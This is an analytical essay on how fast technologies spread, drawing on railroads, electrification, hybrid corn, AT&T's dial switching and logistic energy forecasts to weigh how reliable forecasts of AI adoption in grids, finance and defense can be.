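Families were much less willing to give up electricity than telephones. The share of homes with electric service fell by only about one percentage point between 1929 and 1932, and residential use rose by 22 percent while industrial use fell by 23 percent. Families probably kept their electricity because losing it meant going back to lamps and candles, while they could do without a telephone by writing letters or using a neighbor's.

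The shift from letters to telephone calls followed a smoother curve. Goldsmith (2014), in *The Long-Run Evolution of Infrastructure Services*, argues that a new infrastructure service always replaces some older way of meeting the same need, which for the telephone was partly the letter. Grübler counted calls and letters in France from 1900 to 1985 and found that calls replaced letters with a diffusion time of 53 years. The midpoint came only in 1971, almost a century after Bell's patent. Grübler admits that the count gives a love letter and a business call equal weight. It also measures how people communicated rather than how many had a telephone.

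### The cases compared

In the table below, the start of a railroad network is the year it reached 1 percent of its greatest length. An asterisk marks a value calculated here from a fitted curve or from the shares given above. The other diffusion times are Grübler's.

| Case | Start | Midpoint | Δt (years) | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canals, England | 1761 (Bridgewater Canal) | 1784 | 84 | Length of canals |
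| Canals, US | 1790s | 1835 | 31 | Length of canals |
| Railroads, Britain | 1834 | 1865* | 56.6 | Length of public lines |
| Railroads, France | 1841 | 1876 | 47.1 | Length of lines |
| Railroads, Germany | 1841 | 1882 | 57.0 | Length of lines |
| Railroads, US | 1840 | 1891 | 54.5 | Length of lines |
| Railroads, Russia to 1913 | 1851 | 1890 | 37.4 | Length of lines |
| Railroads, world | 1844 | 1893 | 56.9 | Length of lines |
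| Surfaced roads, US | Before 1904 | 1951 | 64 | Length of surfaced road |
| Electricity, US homes | 1882 (first central station) | 1926* | 37* | Share of homes with service |
| Electricity, US farms | 2 percent by 1920 | 1947* | 32* | Share of farms with service |
| Telephones, US homes | 1876 (patent) | About 1946 | No single curve fits | Share of homes with service |
| Telephone calls, France | Before 1900 | 1971 | 53 | Calls as a share of calls and letters |

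Britain's midpoint is an estimate because Grübler gives only the year of fastest growth, 1858, which comes before the midpoint on a Gompertz curve.

### Where these cases stand among others

Railroads and surfaced roads spread more slowly than most of the changes that researchers have measured. Grübler collected two samples of American cases covering energy, transport, farming, manufacturing, household goods, weapons and social changes such as literacy. The smaller sample has 117 cases and a mean diffusion time of 57.5 years, and the larger has 265 cases and a mean of 41 years. Individual cases took from about two to three hundred years, and in both samples the standard deviation is about as large as the mean.

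A few very slow changes pull these averages up, such as the shift of American workers from farms to factories and then to services, which took about two hundred years. The largest group of cases has diffusion times between 15 and 30 years, so that range is a better guide to a typical case than either average. Home electricity, at 37 years, falls just outside it.

The averages also depend on who chose the cases. The larger sample is the smaller one plus 148 cases that Grübler took from other researchers' studies. Many of these were quick technical replacements, and given the means of the two samples, the 148 cases must average only about 28 years. Grübler's own group had mostly studied large systems, which spread slowly.

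Both samples leave out technologies that failed, so they show how long successful technologies took to spread, but not how likely a new one is to spread at all. Grübler also looked for a general trend toward faster diffusion in more recent times and found none.

Technologies within the same industry can spread at very different speeds. American railroads took about 54 years to build their network, 26 to replace untreated wooden ties with ties treated against rot, and 12 to replace steam locomotives with diesel ones. Soviet railroads took similar times, 27 years to electrify track and 13 to replace steam locomotives, even though the state owned them and planned the investment. AI software may have more in common with a new locomotive than with a new rail line, but surfaced roads took 64 years to spread even though they mostly followed existing routes.

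## What sets the speed of adoption and the level where it stops

American railroads adopted some technologies several times faster than others, so the speed of adoption depends on more than the industry. Economists have looked for the causes by comparing farms, firms and cities that adopted the same technology at different speeds, and historians have looked in company records. Profit matters in nearly all of these studies, but several other factors can hold back a technology that is already profitable.

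### Profitability

Plant breeders make hybrid corn by inbreeding separate lines for several years and then crossing them. The seed yields about 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn. Iowa farmers planted hybrids on 6 percent of their corn acreage in 1935 and 90 percent in 1940. Alabama farmers started about twelve years later and then adopted them half as fast. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, tried to explain such differences by fitting a logistic curve to each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts. He described each area's adoption by the year hybrids reached 10 percent of their ceiling, the slope of the curve, and the ceiling, which is the share of acreage at which adoption levels off.

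Iowa's slope was 1.02, which corresponds to a diffusion time of 4.3 years. Alabama's was 0.51, or 8.6 years, and Tennessee's was 0.34, or about 13 years.

The South started planting hybrid corn late mainly because good seed was not available there earlier. A hybrid bred for Iowa's growing season does badly in Georgia, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region. Seed companies went first to the areas with the most corn, and southern research stations produced few good hybrids before the mid-1940s. Griliches therefore separated the date when good seed became available from the speed at which farmers then accepted it.

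Two measures of profit accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in speed among areas. They were the yield before hybrids arrived, because a 20 percent gain means more bushels on good land, and the number of acres of corn on the average farm. After an adjustment for different ceilings, doubling the earlier yield went with a slope about 48 percent steeper across the districts, and doubling the acreage per farm went with one about 36 percent steeper.

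Griliches thought that a large gain speeds adoption partly because people notice it sooner. Almost no farmers planted all their corn acreage with hybrids at first. Most tested a small plot, and because weather also affects yields, a difference of ten bushels an acre becomes clear much faster than a difference of two. The same reasoning suggests that learning will be slow in critical systems. A program that prevents one blackout in twenty years may be worth a great deal, but its owner will need a long time to confirm that it works.

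Profit is hard to separate from wealth and education in these data, since poor farmers mostly lived where corn grew poorly. An index of living standards added nothing to the explanation once the calculation included yields and acreage. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, also pointed to places such as western Kansas, where farmers were not especially poor but corn did badly and farmers adopted hybrids slowly. This evidence favors profit as the explanation. Corn is an easy case, however, because the extra cost of hybrid seed in Kansas returned an estimated 300 to 1,000 percent, and a farmer who disliked the result could plant something else the next spring.

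Industrial equipment is a harder test because it costs more and lasts longer. Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, modeled how quickly firms copy one another and compared the model with the spread of twelve innovations in four industries, including diesel locomotives and continuous mining machines. Logistic curves fit the data well. Firms copied faster when an innovation's relative profit was higher and the initial investment smaller, and these two factors explained most of the differences in speed. Twelve cases are few, but the finding about profit is more credible because it agrees with the corn results.

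### The life of existing equipment

Farmers plant new seed every year, so they can switch to a better kind without discarding anything that still works. Most organizations own equipment that still works, which can delay adoption. Grübler linked the 12-year diffusion times of cars and catalytic converters to the working lives of the horses that cars replaced and the cars that converters were built into.

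A simple calculation supports this. Suppose every car lasts exactly 12 years and all new cars have converters from a certain date. Owners replace one-twelfth of the fleet each year, so the share with converters goes from 10 to 90 percent in 9.6 years. The actual figure is only slightly longer, and some cars last well beyond the average. For equipment that lasts 40 years, the same calculation gives 32 years, even if every buyer chooses the new kind from the first day.

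Owners can adopt new technology faster by scrapping old equipment early, but Devine found that few American manufacturers did so when electric power arrived. A shoe factory in Maine was still driving its machines from one long shaft in 1962. This delay mainly affects AI software that needs new sensors or remotely controlled switches, because a company may not buy them until the old ones wear out.

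### Reorganizing the factory

Electric motors took 30 years to spread through factories, and their larger gains took even longer to arrive. In a steam-powered factory, long shafts hung under the ceiling, and machines had to stand in rows beneath them. All the shafts turned even if only one machine was working. Friction in the shafts used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

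Replacing the engine with a motor solved none of these problems. In the 1890s some factories moved on to group drive, with a motor and a short shaft for each group of machines. A department could then work overtime while the rest of the plant was idle. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel was only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving was less than 1 percent of those costs.

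Unit drive, with a motor for each machine, usually cost more to install than group drive, partly because the motors needed five to seven times as much total capacity. The main benefit came from removing the shafts and belts, which let managers arrange machines in the order of the work and let overhead cranes move heavy parts anywhere in the building. The light was also better, and a broken motor stopped only one machine. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that factories with electric drive often produced 20 to 30 percent more with the same floor space, machines and workers. These figures came from manufacturers who were keen on electricity, so they probably describe the better results.

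Unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, became the usual method only after the First World War. To get the full benefit, a company with a working factory would have had to move its machines and perhaps put up a new building, while a company building a new plant could design it around motors from the start. Toolmakers also had to adapt machines they had designed for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their products to individual motors. Small manufacturers often could not afford a power plant and had to wait for a utility to serve them. Some utilities tried to speed adoption, and in 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free.

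Output per hour in American manufacturing rose by 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and by 3.1 percent a year afterward. The timing fits the spread of unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor, but much else changed in the 1920s. Nobody collected full statistics on how factories distributed power, so Devine had to use textbooks, engineers' debates and the growth of utilities to date the shift.

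In 1990, economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. The economic historian Paul David argued from this kind of evidence that a technology whose value depends on other changes will show its full effect only after people have made them. Hybrid corn needed hardly any such changes, which helps explain why Iowa's farmers adopted it in about a seventh of the time factories took to adopt motors.

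### Interdependence: telephone switching at AT&T

A task may be hard to automate because much of a company's other work depends on it. Operators connected early telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine that could do this. The story goes that the local operator was a competitor's wife and was sending Strowger's calls to her husband's business.

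AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It converted its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) asked in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* why this took so long. AT&T could raise capital easily, and its engineers had studied automatic switching since the early 1900s. It also owned Western Electric, which made its equipment, so no outside supplier could hold it up.

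The technology partly explains why AT&T was slow to adopt automatic switches in the first thirty years. Early trials saved the company little, because telephone operators were fast and accurate. In 1917 AT&T began advising its regional subsidiaries to install automatic switches in large cities with several exchanges. Its engineers expected the machines to reduce the need for operators by 70 to 80 percent.

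By then AT&T had built its whole business around operators. They looked up numbers, handled emergencies and helped callers who had trouble getting through. They also timed calls and wrote the tickets from which clerks prepared bills. Operators' wages were the main cost that varied with the number of calls, so they affected the prices regulators approved. The telephones had no dials, so callers needed an operator to place calls.

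Taking operators out of local calls therefore meant changing nearly every other part of the telephone system. AT&T had to supply new telephones and directories, rewire exchanges and sometimes build new buildings for them. It had to find other ways to bill customers and answer emergency calls. It used newspapers, radio and film to teach people to dial, and it needed regulators' approval to change its prices. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but a dial with only numbers could not transmit a name. AT&T therefore printed letters next to the digits so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange.

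Feigenbaum and Gross looked for these changes in census records for 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people. After a city switched to dial, its telephone companies employed nearly 50 percent fewer operators and about 30 percent fewer people overall, but more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers. These results are good evidence that automation changed much more than the switchboard. The claim that the need for such changes caused the delay rests mainly on company records.

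They also built a model to show how dependence between tasks can stop automation altogether. In the model, a firm has one task that feeds into all its others, and any two connected tasks cost less when the firm does both by hand or both by machine. If a mismatch costs more than the machine saves on a single task, automating only the shared task loses money, even if the machine is free. The firm can still gain by automating everything at once, but only if the savings cover the cost of all the equipment.

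Large cities adopted automatic telephone switching first because manual switching became much harder as a network grew. A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and more than a billion for 45,000. The savings from a machine therefore grew roughly with the square of the network's size. By 1940 at least part of the service was automatic in 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample, 79 percent of the next 50, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 percent of the rest. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that cities switched earlier where more young women already had jobs, which might have made operators harder to hire.

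Dial service spread through the Bell System, AT&T's network of subsidiaries, more slowly in the 1930s than in the 1920s. Purple Motes' *upgrading U.S. telephone network technology*, a blog post based on federal statistics and historical research, puts dial's share of the system's telephones at 2 percent in 1920, 32 percent in 1930 and 60 percent in 1940. The change in log odds implies a diffusion time, the time to go from 10 to 90 percent, of 14 years at the 1920s rate and 38 years at the 1930s rate. If the 1920s trend had continued, dial would have reached 90 percent in about 1939. The Depression accounts for some of the slowdown, but small exchanges, where dial saved little, also made up a growing share of those not yet converted.

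AT&T's monopoly is another possible reason for the delay. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation encouraged the company to buy machines, because it could use the investment to justify higher rates. They add that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its telephone service and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries and also had little competition, so the comparison is weak evidence against this explanation. In the United States, independent telephone companies had about 400,000 automatic lines in 1915, when the Bell System had none. Competition may have pushed them, but they also had smaller and simpler businesses to change. Some used Strowger's machines in rural exchanges too small to pay for operators around the clock.

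When the U.S. Internal Revenue Service began processing tax returns by computer in the 1960s, it had to introduce new taxpayer numbers, move work from branch offices to central ones and review its entire organization.

### Falling prices

A falling price can produce an S-curve without any imitation or learning. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Can the Nexus of Scaling Laws Coupled with Constant or Variable Elasticity*, show this with a standard model of how buyers divide their money between an old product and a new one. Let p be the price of the new product relative to the old one, and F its share of the quantity that people buy. The model gives:

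F / (1 − F) = c p^(−σ)

The constant c reflects how much buyers like the new product. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily they switch. When the new product's relative price falls by 1 percent, the ratio of new to old purchases rises by about σ percent.

Now suppose that the price falls at a steady rate m, so that p = B e^(−mt), where B is the starting price. Taking logarithms gives:

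ln(F / (1 − F)) = σmt + a constant

This is the straight line of a logistic curve, with slope b = σm, so the diffusion time is ln 81/(σm). If the price falls by 10 percent a year, m is about 0.105. The diffusion time is then about 42 years if σ is 1 and about 10 years if σ is 4. In this model, a higher σ, meaning that buyers switch more readily, makes the curve steeper but does not move its midpoint.

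Many of the obstacles described above would lower σ. Narayanan and Pace mention existing contracts, the cost of finding information, and standards that require extra testing. Some of these ease with time, which would raise σ. In a second version of the model, σ grows as AI systems improve and become better substitutes for human work.

*Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation* (2016) argues that a function with a constant σ cannot represent an S-curve, because switching becomes easier as a transition proceeds and harder again near the end. Narayanan and Pace do get an S-curve from a constant σ, but only because they assume that the price keeps falling at the same rate. If the price stopped falling, the new product's share would stop growing. Their model does not fit hybrid corn, which was very profitable as soon as good varieties were on sale. Farmers still took years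 to switch while they found out whether it worked.

The price in the adoption model should also include everything a buyer must pay for. The price of AI models has recently fallen far faster than 10 percent a year. But if the AI model is a tenth of the cost of a control-room system, and testing, training and integration are the rest, halving the AI model's price cuts the total by only 5 percent. Cheaper AI should therefore speed up the adoption of office chatbots much more than the adoption of programs that operate breakers.

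### Where adoption stops

Adoption stops rising when the people who haven't adopted would gain nothing from it. Griliches found that hybrid corn leveled off at close to 100 percent of corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt, but at only 30 to 60 percent in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas. Yields there were so low and uncertain that the extra bushels often did not pay for the seed. Some farmers in other poor corn areas grew just enough for their households and animals, and had no use for a bigger crop. Yield and acreage, the two measures of profit, accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among states in the level where adoption stopped. Among smaller districts, yield, acreage and capital invested per farm together accounted for only 39 percent.

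These ceilings were rough estimates. Griliches found each one by trying different values until the points fell on a straight line. In the 1957 study, the ceiling was 60 percent in Mississippi and 53 percent in Louisiana, but by 1960 Griliches expected the South to level off at about 70 to 80 percent. He also warned that better hybrids or better markets for corn could raise a ceiling.

Investment in supporting infrastructure can also raise the level where adoption stops. On the dry western edge of the Corn Belt, hybrid seed was profitable on irrigated land, so each new irrigation system added to the acreage where farmers might plant it. Utilities similarly expanded the potential market for electric motors when they ran lines to small manufacturers without power plants. The highest level that AI can reach in a grid may likewise depend on how many substations have sensors and reliable communications.

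A technology can stop spreading before its market is full if a rival displaces it. Federal statistics began to count electronic telephone switches in 1968, ten years before AT&T replaced its last manual exchange. About two decades later, electronic switches served more than 75 percent of American telephones. They had thus begun to displace mechanical switches while mechanical switches were still replacing operators. Factories and utilities that wait long enough may skip a generation of equipment, and they could skip today's AI products in the same way.

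Rules can also reserve a task for people. No such rule applied to corn or telephone switching, so those cases don't show its effect, but the levels of integration make it fairly easy to work out. If a regulator requires a person to approve every order to open a breaker, the ceiling for AI acting without prior approval is zero for that task, though every utility could still use AI to recommend the order. A new decision can change this kind of ceiling in a day, whereas low corn yields or old substations change slowly. A forecast based on past growth would miss such a change.

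### A checklist for grids, finance and defense

A technology can be cheap and profitable and still spread slowly if other conditions have to be met first, as happened with automatic switching. Price and profit are probably the best guides to how fast shallow uses of AI will spread, but for deeper uses, whichever other condition takes longest to meet is likely to matter most. The depth of a use can therefore matter more than its sector. Feigenbaum and Gross cite fraud detection as a use of AI that fits into existing work with few other changes. A program that moved money between banks would affect many more activities.

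The table lists what to check in each sector. Its entries are expectations based on the older cases and on how the three sectors work.

| Cause | Power grid | Finance | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitability | Depends on whether regulators let a utility keep part of the savings | Often easy to see, as when fraud losses fall | No profit to measure, so trials and combat experience have to show the benefit |
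| Equipment life | Long for transformers and breakers, short for office software | Short for most software, longer for old core banking systems | Long for ships and aircraft, short for small drones |
| Reorganization | Control-room procedures and operator training | Approval limits, audits and handling of complaints | Training, tactics and the chain of command |
| Interdependence | High for dispatch, which affects every plant on the network | Low for screening card payments, high for settling accounts between banks | Low for maintenance forecasts, high for choosing targets |
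| Price | Minor where testing and integration cost more than the model | Important for high-volume work such as customer service | Minor where secure computers and testing dominate the cost |
| Saturation level | Small utilities may gain too little, as small telephone exchanges did | Rules may require a person to review some decisions | Rules on the use of force may reserve some decisions for people |

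## How well logistic forecasts have predicted

Anyone who extends a logistic curve into the future assumes that prices, rules, the life of equipment and everything else that affects the pace of adoption will keep having the same combined effect. The best-known test of that assumption comes from forecasts of world energy use. In the 1970s the Italian nuclear physicist Cesare Marchetti used the substitution model to forecast each fuel's share of the world's energy decades later, and enough time has passed to check them.

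### The world energy forecast

Marchetti plotted the log odds of each fuel's share since 1860, found that the substitution model fit them closely, and extended its lines into the 21st century. Marchetti and Nakicenovic noted that wars and a depression had hardly disturbed the shares, "as though the system had a schedule, a will, and a clock." Gross and Needham (2026), in *Toward a New Energy History*, count the graph among the most iconic in the history of energy. Similar graphs informed energy policy in many rich countries during the 1970s.

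They also tested the model by using only the data for 1900 to 1920 to calculate the shares for the next fifty years. The results were close to what happened, and the main error, for natural gas, was about 7 percentage points. This was easier than a real forecast, however, because they had already seen the later data when they chose the model's rules.

The real forecast did much worse. *Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2008) compared it with the outcome at the end of the century. The table's shares for the early 1970s come from *The Pace of Energy Transitions*, a book chapter by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil.

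| Fuel | Early 1970s | Forecast for about 2000 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 48% | 25% | 37% |
| Natural gas | 20% | 52% | 25% |
| Coal | 27% | 10% | 25% |

Marchetti was right that oil would lose share and gas would gain it, but both changed much more slowly than the model predicted, and coal's share hardly changed. The model's errors for the three fuels add up to 54 percentage points, compared with 18 for assuming that the shares of the early 1970s would last. Coal then gained share, and by 2008 it supplied 29 percent of the world's commercial energy and twice as much energy as in 1973.

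Some of the national forecasts were further off. Marchetti and Nakicenovic projected from their curves that oil would virtually disappear from West Germany's energy supply by 2000. They wondered whether cars would run on methanol or hydrogen instead, but German cars were still running on gasoline and diesel in 2000.

### Why the forecast failed

Smil argued in 2000 that Marchetti had been wrong to think that outside events could not influence the energy system. After 1973, when oil exporters sharply raised their prices, many forces reshaped the system, and the steady replacement of one fuel by another gave way to nearly constant shares. According to Devezas and colleagues, the causes Smil suggested include the return of coal, the troubles of nuclear power, the collapse of the Soviet Union and efficiency gains in China. Governments also reacted to the oil shock, as when the United States set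 efficiency standards for cars, buildings and appliances. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had considered the price rise but expected it to make little difference, since similar rises in the past had not changed the rates of substitution.

The oil shock can't be the whole explanation, because Modis (2024) found in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* that coal and gas had already begun to deviate from their predicted paths in the mid-1960s.

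Devezas and colleagues replied that substitution had continued but that Marchetti had counted the wrong competitors. They combined oil and gas into one fuel, because the same companies often extract both with similar methods, and they treated energy efficiency as a competitor. If the world gets 1.5 times as much economic output from each unit of energy as it once did, a fuel with 45 percent of the market counts as 30 percent, and the other 15 points go to efficiency. With both changes, the logistic pattern continues through the end of the century.

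Many forecasts published between 1960 and 1979 overestimated American energy use in 2000 by at least 40 to 50 percent, mostly because experts underestimated savings from efficiency. But adding a competitor to the model after a forecast has failed makes the model very hard to refute, since forecasters will nearly always have left one out. A forecaster in 1977 would have needed to know in advance that efficiency was the competitor to add.

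### How the result depends on what is counted

Modis agrees that Marchetti's picture is no longer valid, but grouped the fuels differently, putting oil with coal because both pollute heavily. The 2019 version of this forecast used data up to 2017 and also combined gas with hydropower. It put the share of world energy from renewables other than hydropower at 1.6 percent in 2025 and 5.4 percent in 2050. *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (Modis, 2024) updated the forecast with data up to 2020 and raised those shares to 10 percent in 2025 and 28 percent in 2050.

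Renewables grow at similar speeds in the two forecasts, with implied diffusion times on the log-odds scale of about 86 years in the first and about 75 in the second. But the first starts from 1.1 percent of world energy in 2018 and the second from 7 percent in 2022. That gap reflects restated statistics and new groups, in which Modis listed gas and hydropower separately, rather than sixfold growth in four years. Applying the older growth rate to the newer starting point gives 24 percent in 2050, so most of the fivefold increase in the forecast came from measuring the current share differently.

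Modis also fitted a logistic curve to the world's total energy use. The first forecast put its midpoint in 1997, give or take three years, with 90 percent confidence. The update put it in 2005, well outside that range. The range allowed for random scatter around the curve, but not for revised data or the possibility that a single logistic was the wrong curve.

Devezas and colleagues extended the trend in fuel shares and projected that nuclear power and renewables together would reach a 60 percent share in 2100. When they corrected the same data for efficiency, the projected date moved to 2040.

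Somebody forecasting AI in banks would have to choose between breadth (the share of banks that use AI) and depth (the share of transactions that AI can block without approval) before fitting a curve, because the two have different starting points and saturation levels.

### Estimating the saturation level too early

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted some 35,000 curves to simulated data with random errors to measure how far a fitted saturation level, K, is likely to be from the true one. If the data covered at least the first half of the curve and each point was accurate to within 10 percent, the error in K was less than 20 percent with 90 percent confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the same rule with 95 percent confidence. The rule doesn't cover data that end before the midpoint, and it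 is hard to apply because a forecaster has to know K to locate the midpoint.

In Modis's fits, the estimated error in the final level was much smaller when the data covered more of the curve. It was 2.8 percent for American oil from conventional wells, where the data covered 85 percent of the curve, and 30 percent for oil from fracking, where they covered 30 percent. The error estimate for fracking assumes that production will follow a logistic curve to the end.

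Suppose two technologies each grow from 0.5 to 5 percent adoption in ten years, but one will level off at 30 percent and the other at 90 percent.

| Year | Adoption if K is 30% | Adoption if K is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 5 | 1.65% | 1.60% |
| 8 | 3.26% | 3.19% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 12 | 7.4% | 7.7% |
| 15 | 12.2% | 14.4% |
| 20 | 21.1% | 34.4% |
| 30 | 29.0% | 78.0% |

The curves stay within 0.08 percentage points of each other for the first ten years. A survey of 1,000 companies at that stage would have a standard error of up to about 0.7 points, so no ordinary survey could tell them apart. Their diffusion times are also nearly the same, about 18 and 19 years. Twenty years later, fewer than a third of companies have one technology and more than three-quarters have the other.

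The curves match because a technology far below its saturation level, K, grows at nearly its full rate whatever K is. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) conclude that early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate and very little about the saturation level. They also give an example of an S-curve that grows exponentially until it reaches half of K and then slows, so even unlimited, error-free data from before that point would not reveal K.

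Fitted logistic curves tend to put the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates of the ceiling, K, tend toward about twice the current level, so the midpoint always seems to be now. Modis (2007) likewise warns that fitting programs are biased toward a low ceiling. A study published in July 2020 used a logistic model, among other methods, to predict that COVID-19 would infect 14.12 million people in total worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many cases.

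Early adopters may also differ from everyone else. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic in a population where 10 percent of people differed from the rest in immunity and incubation period. With two different sets of values, the case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply. The first power companies to use AI may have the best data and the most engineers, and their pace would then be of little use for predicting how fast small rural utilities will follow.

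### The technologies that stalled

Like Grübler's samples, most sets of fitted curves leave out technologies that failed. This survivor bias distorts averages, and it can also make success look certain. If 100 technologies reach 5 percent of their markets, 60 might go on to take over while 40 stall at 10 percent. A historian who collects only the 60 will get 60 good fits and may conclude that any technology with 5 percent of its market is certain to take over. The sample would be the same if 400 had stalled instead of 40.

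Nuclear power supplied 10 percent of the world's electricity only 27 years after the first plant opened in 1956, but its growth largely stopped in the 1980s. By then its share was well past the few percent at which Fisher and Pry expected a newcomer to eventually take the whole market. They did warn that a "locked" part of a market might prevent a complete takeover, and Gross and Needham report that new energy sources have almost never wholly replaced old ones.

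Marchetti and Nakicenovic's 300 close fits are also weaker evidence than 300 independent fits would be, because they came from 60 sets of data, all about energy, many of which overlapped. West Germany, France and OECD Europe, for example, were moving from coal to oil and gas in the same decades. Anything that made fuel shares change smoothly in all these places before 1973 would have produced many good fits at once.

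### The case for the method

Many substitutions that ran to completion fit logistic curves closely, such as those that Fisher and Pry collected. Outside substitution, conventional American oil production has followed one logistic curve for about a century. Even the world energy forecast was partly right, at least in the version of the graph that Marchetti published in 1987. When Modis added data to that version, oil stayed near its predicted path until about 2007, but coal and gas did not stay near theirs.

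Modis regards logistic growth as a natural law that holds under "natural circumstances," which include every kind of event that occurred during the years covered by the data. If competitors launched powerful new products in those years, another such launch is no reason to doubt the forecast, but a nuclear war would be. A moderate error does not refute the method either. For example, a forecast by Modis of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low after ten years, which was within the expected error.

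The usefulness of logistic forecasts depends largely on whether anyone can recognize an unprecedented event before the forecast fails. Price shocks had occurred before 1973, so a forecaster following Modis's rule could reasonably have treated the oil embargo as natural. Modis treats fracking as the equivalent of a mutation, but that was easier to see once it had changed American production. A review of past energy forecasts, which Berkeley Lab summarizes, draws the opposite lesson: "Do not assume fixed laws of human behavior." For world energy, the review's advice would have worked better. Marchetti once told Modis that anything that begins and ends its existence will fit a logistic. If so, a close fit to a finished substitution is little evidence that the next forecast will be right.

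### What a forecaster can do with early data

Short-term forecasts are fairly reliable. In the table of two technologies, a forecaster at year 10 who guessed the wrong saturation level would be off by only 0.3 percentage points at year 12 and about 2 points at year 15. The early growth rate largely determines adoption over the next few years, and forecasters can estimate that rate reasonably well from early data if the growth does not depend on a temporary subsidy.

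For longer forecasts, forecasters have to get the saturation level from evidence other than the curve, such as the number of substations with suitable sensors or a rule that a person must approve each payment above some amount. Where that evidence is unclear, they can calculate several cases to see which results depend on the assumption. Marchetti and Nakicenovic did this for the growth rate of nuclear power, which then had about 2 percent of the market. They drew one curve in which its share reached 6 percent in 2000 and another in which it reached 10 percent. The choice strongly affected their forecast for gas but made little difference to the one for coal.

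Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a K fitted before the midpoint as a lower bound, because the true level has often turned out higher. If resistance builds quickly while adoption is still low, they suggest treating it as an upper bound instead. Office uses of AI probably fit the general rule, but the exception may apply to AI that operates breakers or selects targets, since regulators and commanders are likely to object well before most organizations have adopted it.

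For a technology that succeeds, a forecaster can start with the 15 to 30 years of Grübler's largest group of completed cases, and separately estimate the chance that the technology stalls. The midpoint is much harder to predict. The two technologies in the table reach theirs in about years 16 and 22, and a forecaster can't tell from the first ten years of data which date is right.

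## How fast AI has spread so far, and whether past rates apply to it

Most of the data on how fast AI is spreading cover less than four years, because they begin around November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Such a short record is little help in predicting the level at which adoption will level off. The data also cover the whole economy, where most AI use is office work.

### What the surveys count

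The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming run the main American survey of generative AI use. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), they modeled their questions on ones the Census Bureau had asked about computers since 1984, so that they could compare the two technologies. They define generative AI, name a few products, and ask employed people, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The question does not specify a time period, and in late 2024 about one in seven of the people who answered yes had not used it for work in the previous week. The newest results are on Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

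The Census Bureau asks roughly 200,000 businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the last two weeks. The bureau has changed the question twice in a year (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services," and since then it has asked about AI in "any of its business functions." In October 2026, following an executive order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" and added in brackets that this used to be called AI.

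Other counts of AI use differ in whom they cover and what they count as use. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes two. The payments company Ramp counts its business customers that paid for an AI product in a given month. The consulting firm McKinsey asks people in 97 countries whether their organization regularly uses AI in at least one function, and more than a third of respondents work for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. For individuals, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup study of weekly use, and *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) reports a technology trade association's count of everyone who has ever tried it.

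| Who | What counts as use | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults (Wham) | Has ever used generative AI | Published November 2026 | 75% |
| US adults aged 18–64 (Harvard University) | Uses generative AI for any purpose | August 2026 | 60.8% |
| Employed US adults aged 18–64 (Harvard University) | Uses generative AI for their job | August 2026 | 40.5% |
| US employees (Chalfant) | Uses AI at least weekly | Published October 2026 | 28% |
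| Organizations in 97 countries (McKinsey) | Uses AI regularly in at least one function | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |
| Firms in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | Actively uses AI | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| Ramp's US business customers | Paid for an AI product that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| US employers (Census Bureau) | Used AI in any function in the last two weeks | October 2026 | 24% |

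The Census figure is the best guide to American firms in general, since it includes very small ones and isn't limited to one company's customers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the Ramp result as more than half of all businesses, but that result covers only Ramp's customers, which may buy more software than most businesses.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, note that 35 to 40 percent of American workers once reported using AI on the job when only 5 to 7 percent of firms did. They conclude that most of the gap came from how the surveys measured use. A firm that used AI only for marketing, for example, could truthfully have answered no to the Census Bureau's question. When the question was broadened, the reported share of firms using AI rose from about 10 percent to about 17 percent within weeks.

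### Comparing technologies at the same age

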